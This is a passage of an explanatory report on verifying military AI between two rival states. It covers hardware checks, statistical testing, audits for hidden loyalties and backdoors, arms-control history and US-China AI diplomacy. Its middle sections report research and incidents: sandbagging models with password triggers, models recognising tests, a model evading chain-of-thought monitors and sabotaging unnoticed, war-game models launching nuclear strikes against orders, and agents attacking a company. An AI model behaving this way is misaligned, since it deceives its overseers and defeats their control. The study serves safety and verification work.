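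Harack and colleagues suggest leaving the advanced chips untrusted and surrounding them with simple hardware that both sides can check. A device on the cables could record or block data entering or leaving the chips. They think engineers might develop and install these devices after several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread. In A's network, the device could act as the checkpoint between the model and the launcher, though false output from the untrusted chip could still mislead an operator into approving a shot.

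Factories with older equipment could make the checking devices while both states watch, and inspectors can already image single-layer chips with large features. These chips are slower, though. Kütt and Glaser's prototype takes about 50 microseconds to process one gamma ray, which is fast enough for a warhead inspection but far too slow to fingerprint a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Many chips fall between these extremes, and Harack and colleagues want researchers to find out how complex a finished chip can be and still be checked.

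They also recommend publishing the designs and paying anyone who finds a serious flaw, because two governments working alone could both miss it. But a published design doesn't prove that the actual device matches it, so B would still need to pick copies at random and take them apart.

### A trial in which both sides cheat

Kütt and Glaser's standard for success is that the host must be willing to let the equipment measure a truly secret object, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result. To have that confidence, the inspector may need to take the equipment away afterwards. No system has met both conditions at once. The British and Norwegian exercises couldn't show how their equipment would stand up to deception, because nobody in them tried to cheat.

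A and B could test the reader in a trial where each side tries to cheat. In each round, A's engineers would secretly decide whether to alter the reader, and B would say whether they had. B's engineers would also try to use the reader to steal a dummy secret from the computer it examined, and A would try to stop them. Some rounds would have to use an unaltered reader, or B could get a perfect score by reporting an alteration every time. If B detected the alteration in all of 59 altered rounds, it could be 95 per cent confident of missing fewer than one in 20 alterations of the kind A had tried. A would want equally strong evidence against leaks.

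Neither intelligence service would use its best methods in front of the other, so a failure would be more conclusive than a pass. Outside teams competing for large prizes could partly make up for the methods held back. In the last round, A would connect the reader to a working fire-control computer loaded with its real software, then let B take the reader home. If A refused, the reader would fail Kütt and Glaser's standard, however well it had done in earlier rounds.

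## Can tests show whom a trained model serves?

Even if the reader passes such a trial and both governments accept its green light as proof that computer 217 contains the approved model, B would not know whether the model should have been approved. An engineer can read an ordinary program line by line and see what it will do with an order to fire, but a large trained model is a file of billions of numbers that nobody can yet read in this way.

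### Three claims about one model

A could make three claims about the model in computer 217, each harder to prove than the last.

| What A claims | What would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The declared model is loaded | A matching fingerprint | The declared model may itself be disloyal |
| The model behaves as declared in tests | Clean results in many simulated engagements | It may behave differently in situations nobody simulated |
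| The model has no hidden loyalty or aim that appears only in use | No method that rivals would accept exists yet | The loyalty may appear once, on the day of a coup |

A matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the one both sides tested. If someone at a supplier gave the model a secret loyalty to one of A's generals before the first inspection, the fingerprint would still match at every later inspection. Attestation would even help keep the disloyal model in place, because B would object if A replaced it without notice.

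Tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. Harack and colleagues treat any measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, because users normally keep discovering new abilities for months after a release. They also describe a model built to hide an ability until it receives a password. State A could use such a model to cheat on an agreement that banned, for example, software for planning attacks on State B's radars.

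Testing is also harder if a large system consists of several models. In A's network, one model might sort the tracks, another rank the threats and a third assign the interceptors. Each could pass its own test while the combination did something the agreement forbids.

### What 30,000 clean engagements prove

Suppose B's engineers draw 30,000 simulated engagements at random from a large collection, and the model makes no mistake in any of them. If it really failed once in 10,000 engagements on average, the chance of 30,000 clean results would be 0.9999 multiplied by itself 30,000 times, or about 5 per cent. So B can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the number of clean tests.)

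That limit is useful but not very strict. If A's network classifies 5,000 airliners a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 would still allow about one mistake every two days. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10 million, B would need 30 million simulated engagements without a failure. A data centre could probably run that many, but it would be harder to make the simulations resemble a war.

Random tests can reveal rare misbehaviour if the simulations are realistic enough. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which researchers put language models in charge of imaginary countries. The models usually chose peaceful actions, but most occasionally chose a violent one or a nuclear strike. In later experiments with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These experiments used a written game, so they are weak evidence of how often a fire-control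 model would disobey, but they give B a reason to run many tests.

The calculation fails for planted behaviour. Suppose the model misbehaves only when a particular 12-digit number appears in the radar data. The chance that 30,000 random numbers include it is about 3 in 100 million. B's limit would still be correct for engagements like the ones it tested, but whoever planted the behaviour can send the number whenever they like. Cryptographers have also proved, under their field's usual assumptions, that some planted behaviour can escape every efficient test.

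### Searching for something that somebody hid

Researchers test auditors by giving a model a known secret and asking them to find it. In a game Anthropic ran in 2025, teams with different levels of access searched a model for a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, which describes the same research, asking the model directly did not work under realistic conditions, but tools that examine its internal activity could recover the objective.

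In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors did worse when the other side tried harder to fool them. The study, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI, looked at models that deliberately hide what they can do. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on some tasks unless given a password. The team could also give any of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make honest ones look suspicious.

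The auditors, a team of three or four, had 160 person-hours to question the models and measure their internal activity. They judged only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two dishonest models and accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

Training did succeed in making both dishonest models show their full ability on a task, and a single worked example was enough. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which led to false accusations. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

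A and B could do the same before they record the approved fingerprint. However, training models on tasks where they already behaved honestly did not remove the problem on other tasks, so the training needs examples of the situation in which a model misbehaves. If a model has a secret loyalty, only the person who planted it may know what that situation is. This training also conflicts with another possible safeguard. Harack and colleagues mention research on models that resist further training. Such models would be harder to tamper with after an inspection, but inspectors could not use training to bring out their hidden abilities.

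Sheshadri and colleagues tested detection on a larger scale, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could offer ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. On the group of models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool did much better than conversation. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but on average they made the agent slightly less successful with models given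 the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

These figures may understate how well auditing can work, because the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might use the tools better. They may also overstate it, because all 56 models had something to hide. The experiment therefore didn't measure how often the auditor would accuse an honest model, which would matter a great deal to A.

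The experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* come closest to what A and B fear, because the models secretly favoured a particular politician. Auditors using five questioning techniques found nothing when they didn't know who the politician was, even if they knew what activated the loyalty. When they knew who the politician was, the best technique succeeded 17 per cent of the time on one model, and many combinations of technique and model never succeeded.

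An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the circumstances brought out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. But the smallest unmodified model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of conversations. The models were fairly small by current standards and each technique was tried only 30 times on each model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### What B would miss if it saw only a score

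The auditors in all these experiments could at least read the models' answers. In the neutral data centre, B would send in secret questions and receive only a result, so it would have less access than the auditors who found nothing.

B could make up for some of this with a list of suspects. If it named 50 people and governments who might benefit, and 200 circumstances that might activate a loyalty to them, it would have 10,000 combinations to test, or 200,000 conversations at 20 per combination. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes exhaustive searches like this as too expensive even for a fairly short list. Two governments could probably afford this one, but it would work only if the list included the right beneficiary and something close to the right circumstances.

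Checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. An AI monitor read 100 random examples from each of several training sets and rated how worrying each one was. When one example in eight was planted, five of the seven that received the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are very small, and according to the paper, a more sophisticated attacker might be able to make planted examples look innocent. Sampling also helps only if planted examples are fairly common. If one example in 10,000 were planted, a random sample of 100 would contain one only about 1 per cent of the time, so the monitor would have to read the whole training set.

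A would probably guard its training data even more closely than its model. The data would include recordings of B's own aircraft, which would show B what A's radars can detect and at what distance. The monitor could run in the neutral data centre and report only how many suspicious examples it found. But A would then have to let someone read those examples to decide whether they were harmless.

B could instead ask to measure the model's internal activity. Taylor and colleagues found that such measurements correctly indicated that one dishonest model was being deceptive across many tasks, which questioning had not done. But a habit of using double negatives was enough to cause false alarms about honest models. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that methods for understanding a model's internal workings can't yet provide evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive.

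A company can act on evidence that persuades its own engineers. Between rival states, however, state A's experts would have strong reason to dispute a finding that embarrassed their government, and state B would have no measurement as objective as a neutron count to support its answer.

### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may also pass because it realises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that models were becoming more aware of being tested. Taylor and colleagues write that leading models can already recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it.

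The model in computer 217 wouldn't need much sophistication to tell a test from real use. Simulated radar tracks may be smoother than real ones, and a model could respond differently to each. B's engineers could reduce this risk by replaying recorded radar data, or by running the model on live data with the launcher disconnected. But both methods would use peacetime data, so neither would expose the model to the conditions of a real war.

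Developers have had another source of evidence in the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. A second model can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that this monitoring works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

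The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed report, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". As quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the same report covers tests in which OpenAI left the model's signals alone and tests in which it encouraged the model to evade the monitors.

OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade. It found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and saw no evidence that the model was hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

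Part of the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model is not in ordinary language, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first news report about this design had caused undue alarm.

The chain of thought would probably be little help with computer 217. A model that has only seconds to identify a missile may write nothing down, and Taylor and colleagues point out that a model directly trained to hide something doesn't need to reason about it in writing. Monitoring the chain of thought would be more useful for the slower models that help a general staff plan, but A would be very unlikely to let B read that text during a war.

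Even a developer with full access to its own systems can be slow to discover what they have done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent account of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. B's inspectors would probably need longer, because they would have far less access to A's network.

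### Questions that A may not see

B can't show A its test questions in advance, because A could train the model to pass them. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend that states keep tests that they never reveal to anyone. But A would then have to let its model answer questions that A can't see, and B could use those questions to spy. For example, B might test whether A's model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, and so find a weakness in A's defences.

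Suppose B submits 1,000 simulated tracks, of which 900 are ordinary aircraft and 100 are bombers using a new decoy. If the model scores 90 per cent instead of 100, B can infer that the decoy works. A could insist that the neutral site report only whether the score was above 85 per cent. B would then learn nothing about the decoy, but it would also miss a hidden behaviour that appeared in 100 of the 1,000 tests. Any report detailed enough for B to detect small irregularities in the model would also let it detect small weaknesses in A's defences.

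Somebody could check B's questions before the model sees them. If the checker worked for A, the questions would no longer be secret, and if he worked for B, A would not trust him. Software could do the checking instead, but then somebody would have to check the software. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. They don't claim to have solved it, but they suggest several partial remedies:

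- Assessors from neutral states could read the questions.
- B could declare exactly what its test measures, and the neutral site could replace some of the questions with public ones on the same subject. If the results changed sharply, A would have reason to doubt the declaration.
- B could commit itself to a set of questions, by handing over their fingerprint, before it sees the program that will check them. If the questions had another purpose, B would risk exposure, or would have to refuse a reasonable check. A could use each checking program only once, because B could prepare for it the next time.

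Neutral assessors would need to know a lot about radar to recognise the decoy. Even then, they might not know why B was asking. B has a good reason to ask how the model treats tracks that resemble its patrol aircraft, since it wants to keep those aircraft safe. But the answer would also help B disguise a bomber as a patrol aircraft.

### What would change the assessment

On the evidence in late 2026, B could treat a clean test as good evidence against ordinary mistakes, if the simulations were realistic, but as very weak evidence against a planted loyalty. The most persuasive new evidence would be a blind trial in which auditors found planted loyalties without knowing who benefited, and with no more access than A would allow. The people who planted the loyalties would have to be as skilled as a foreign intelligence service. The trial would also need many honest models, because showing that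 a method wrongly flags fewer than one in 100 would require testing about 300 of them without a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues used ten models and one team of auditors, and say their results can't support statistical guarantees.

Trials on real fire-control models might give better results than these experiments, which all used language models. A language model can receive almost any text, while a fire-control model may receive only a few dozen measurements for each track, so inspectors could search a larger share of the possible inputs. But if armies start using general-purpose models for fire control, inspectors will lose this advantage.

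B could also gain confidence if the two states checked the training data and a full record of the training in the neutral data centre, rather than looking for the loyalty in the finished model. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could use such records to verify rules about how a state trained a model, but they warn that hidden abilities may be hard to find even with full access. A trial in which inspectors reliably found a few planted examples among millions, without showing the rest to anyone, would be a strong reason to reconsider.

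Other findings would justify more pessimism. If newer models concealed misbehaviour from monitors without being told to, B could no longer assume that its test results reflect the model's normal behaviour. The same would be true if auditors' success rates fell as models became better at recognising tests.

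## What rival governments have agreed to and allowed to be checked

Better tests would help A and B only if their governments agreed to use them and kept admitting inspectors when relations got worse. The best evidence on whether rivals will do this comes from New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. There is much less evidence on military AI, because the United States and China have exchanged statements about it but have not sent inspectors to each other.

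### Eighteen inspections a year

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other 18 times a year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, ten of these inspections were for bases with deployed weapons and eight were for sites that held only non-deployed ones.

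At a missile base, inspectors checked the host's latest declaration and counted the re-entry vehicles on a missile, the cones that carry its warheads. They also counted the weapons on heavy bombers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The host could cover the cones to hide secret details, but inspectors had to be able to tell how many there were, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The cover worked like a simple information barrier, and A and B could count interceptors the same way.

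The inspectors never examined command software. After a visit they knew how many warheads a missile carried, but not which computers would pass on a launch order or who held the codes. A faction's capture of a missile does not change how many warheads it carries, so counting them would not have revealed a capture by any of the three routes.

The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications under New START by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal survey. All the inspections took place before the end of March 2020, in the treaty's first nine years or so. The two countries' combined quota over nine years comes to 324 inspections, so both must have used nearly every visit the treaty allowed, including in the years after Russia took Crimea in 2014.

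The two governments agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States gave notice of a new inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection. It complained that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors away, but the United States replied that nothing prevented them from coming. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty on 21 February 2023. A week later Russia stopped supplying all the data and notifications the treaty required, according to the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they still observed the treaty's numerical limits, but neither could send inspectors to check.

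New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump ignored the offer and argued for a new treaty that would include China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Axios reported that negotiators had discussed an informal extension of at least six months, but the Kremlin said any extension would have to be formal. On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level link between their armed forces.

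Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin said they were overdue (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American or Russian one.

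This record suggests that hostile governments can admit each other's inspectors for years, but that a war can end the visits just when A and B would most want the information. An agreement between them would therefore need some limits that B can check from outside, such as limits on where A places its launchers, which B's satellites could still observe after A had sent the inspectors home.

### From nuclear weapons to "any military decisions"

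American and Chinese officials discussed military AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement covers the decision but not the software a president might rely on to learn that an attack is under way. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

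The official talks then lapsed for two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue between their governments. They met again at the White House in September, and War on the Rocks (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) It also announced a channel for communicating about SI incidents. China said that the dialogue on AI could continue and that "AI must be kept under human control".

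Neither the dialogue nor the channel included any means of verification or enforcement. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

It is uncertain whether the exchange promised by November took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying on 10 November that "we have begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". He also said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but news reports of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue. The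 details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

The broadest promise became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC in an interview that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him in full.

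VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". That remark is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention military decisions, so the public evidence for the military promise is mainly one American official's description of it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes.

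If A and B had made the same promises, their scope would matter as soon as computer 217 fired on an airliner.

| Statement | What it covers | Would it apply to computer 217 firing on an airliner? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No, because the interceptor is not nuclear |
| September 2026, dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | No, because it limits no weapon |
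| September 2026, incident channel | Messages about AI incidents | Only if both governments count this as an incident |
| November 2026, as Bessent described it | Human involvement in military decisions | It depends on what "involved" and "major" mean |

Bessent gave two versions of the last promise. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A single interceptor launch may not be a major operation. A could also claim that switching on automatic mode counts as human involvement in every later shot. B might disagree, but it would have no text from the promise to cite.

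### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have spent more than a decade discussing similar definitions in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

A group of government experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The report contains elements of a possible agreement but doesn't specify whether the agreement should be legally binding. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the same group, defines lethal autonomous weapons much as the US Defense Department does.

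Governments agreed on the text but read it differently. Turkey put on record that the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wanted to go further and ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

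The member states then met for a week in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

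Neither of these reports mentions inspectors or any other means of verification. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), which explains the dispute in more detail, doesn't either. The three reports don't show whether any draft contains a verification clause. The recorders that Gubrud and Altmann designed for a ban on autonomous weapons could serve as the technical part of such a clause, but governments that oppose binding rules are unlikely to let a foreign body check their recordings.

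### The case for talking first

Supporters of confidence-building measures think A and B should not wait for inspectors. These measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that lower the risk of misjudgement without verifying compliance. War on the Rocks argues that the great powers have little interest in new arms control. AI also makes cheating hard to detect, and governments don't want to disclose what their systems can do. A hotline avoids these obstacles because neither side has to reveal its software or give up a weapon.

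Rivals can hold talks without trusting each other. A participant in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Their shared interest is in avoiding an accidental war. The Center for International Security and Strategy, the Chinese institute in that dialogue, warns that a rival could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for intentional escalation. War on the Rocks says that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

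Two members of the dialogue published proposals in September 2026, shortly before the White House summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be compromised, and that the victim might not be able to tell an accident from an ordered attack. B would face similar problems if someone captured A's network.

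Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other treated it as an attack.

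The Straits Times reports that neither government publicly endorsed the proposals. The incident channel the two governments announced later that month resembles the proposed hotline, but they did not say whether their armed forces would run it. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement resembles the call for human control, but it includes no definition of human control.

American and Soviet leaders set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries agreed to add centres for exchanging notifications, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended their use to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. A channel built for one danger has therefore proved useful for others, even when relations were poor.

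In the first minutes after an accident, a call between A and B could be more useful than any fingerprint. If computer 217 shot down B's airliner, A's government could immediately tell B that nobody had ordered the launch and that it was switching the network off. B would still be angry, but it would have a reason not to bomb A's batteries.

An American-Chinese channel needs several arrangements that did not yet exist in autumn 2026. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country is a likely trigger. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear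 command should quickly reach both leaders.

### A call from whoever is in control

A rival cannot tell who is in control from a promise it cannot check or from a telephone call. A's government might truthfully tell B that the launch was an accident and ask it to wait. A general who had captured the network and ordered the launch could say the same thing to gain time to prepare the next attack. A's lawful government could also say it falsely, to escape blame for an attack it had ordered.

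A could make the message more believable by doing something that B can observe, such as switching off the radars that guide its interceptors. B's listening stations should notice this quickly. A captor could do the same, but the interceptors would be useless until he switched the radars on again, and B would notice that too. However, an honest government that had lost control of the network might be unable to switch off anything. A could also hand over the sealed recording of the engagement later.

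A hotline call may go unanswered. Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023 during the dispute over what Washington called a spy balloon. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, says Chinese officials don't want to communicate until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. A hotline between the armed forces wouldn't shorten that delay unless the officers who answered it had permission to speak.

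Even a cooperative government might not know what to tell a rival. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. A ministry that depended on the company's report could have told a rival very little in the first hours, or could have denied responsibility in good faith and later had to retract the denial.

War on the Rocks accepts many of these limits. It notes that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Negotiating such measures can also become an end in itself. It still considers well-designed communication an improvement in many cases, and suggests that departures from an agreed routine could give early warning. If A's command centre answered a test call from B every morning, and one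 day a stranger or nobody answered, B would have a reason to look more closely. In August 1991 a dead communications line at Foros was the first sign that something was wrong, although Soviet officers noticed it, not a rival state.

### When a warning is early enough

A warning of capture helps only if B has time to act and knows what to do. Suppose one of B's airliners is 40 kilometres outside the range of A's interceptors and flying towards them at 800 kilometres an hour. It will be in range in three minutes. If B checks the fingerprint of A's software every ten minutes, it will take five minutes on average to notice a change, by which time the airliner may have been shot down. If B checks every minute, the average delay falls to 30 seconds, which leaves two and a half minutes to turn the airliner away.

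That is enough time for an air traffic controller to act, but not for a cabinet to meet. The controller would therefore need standing permission to turn aircraft back whenever an alarm arrived, even though most alarms would probably be false. B would have to accept those diversions in advance.

A would also need to know the plan. If B responded to an alarm by putting its bombers on alert, loyal generals in A might conclude that B was about to attack and had invented the alarm as an excuse. The two governments could agree beforehand that B would move its aircraft away from the border, that A would cut the power to its launchers if it still could, and that neither would send forces forward while they talked. Without such an agreement, B might have to choose between ignoring the warning and destroying the batteries.

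New START shows what can happen when one side detects a violation but has no effective response. Russia openly refused inspections in August 2022, so detecting the violation required no special sensors. The United States formally found Russia in violation five months later. In March 2023 it withheld its own twice-yearly data, and in June it stopped sending Russia daily notifications. American officials called these steps proportionate and reversible, and said they wanted Russia to return to compliance. Russia did not, and each side knew less about the other's forces as a result.

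Copying a violation in this way makes some sense against a government that has chosen to break an agreement, but much less if A's government is the victim of a faction or of altered software. If B stopped sharing its data as punishment, A's leaders would lose information while trying to regain control of their network, and they would have a reason to hide the next capture. A better rule might be to spare A any penalty if it reports a capture promptly and lets B confirm that it has ended, but to penalize A if B discovers that it concealed one.

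### The next step

Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, told VOA that Washington and Beijing could most easily start by discussing the risks each sees. Other experts suggested exchanging information about recent incidents and safety practices. These steps would help the two governments understand each other, but they would be little evidence that either would let the other check its weapons. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

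The two presidents could have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. If they put the Shenzhen agreement in writing and defined "major" and "involved", each would have a text to hold the other to. They could also let each side make unannounced test calls on the incident channel and record how long the other took to answer. The calls would reveal nothing about any weapon, and a government that doesn't intend to answer in a crisis would find it hard to keep answering them promptly for long.

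Unlike these two steps, a small joint trial would test whether the two governments are willing to accept inspection. They could start with the trial in which each side tries to cheat the shared reader, and run it on retired fire-control computers with dummy software. This would put few current secrets at risk and show which methods both sides could accept. A government that refused even this trial would be very unlikely to let inspectors examine a computer that guards its airspace.
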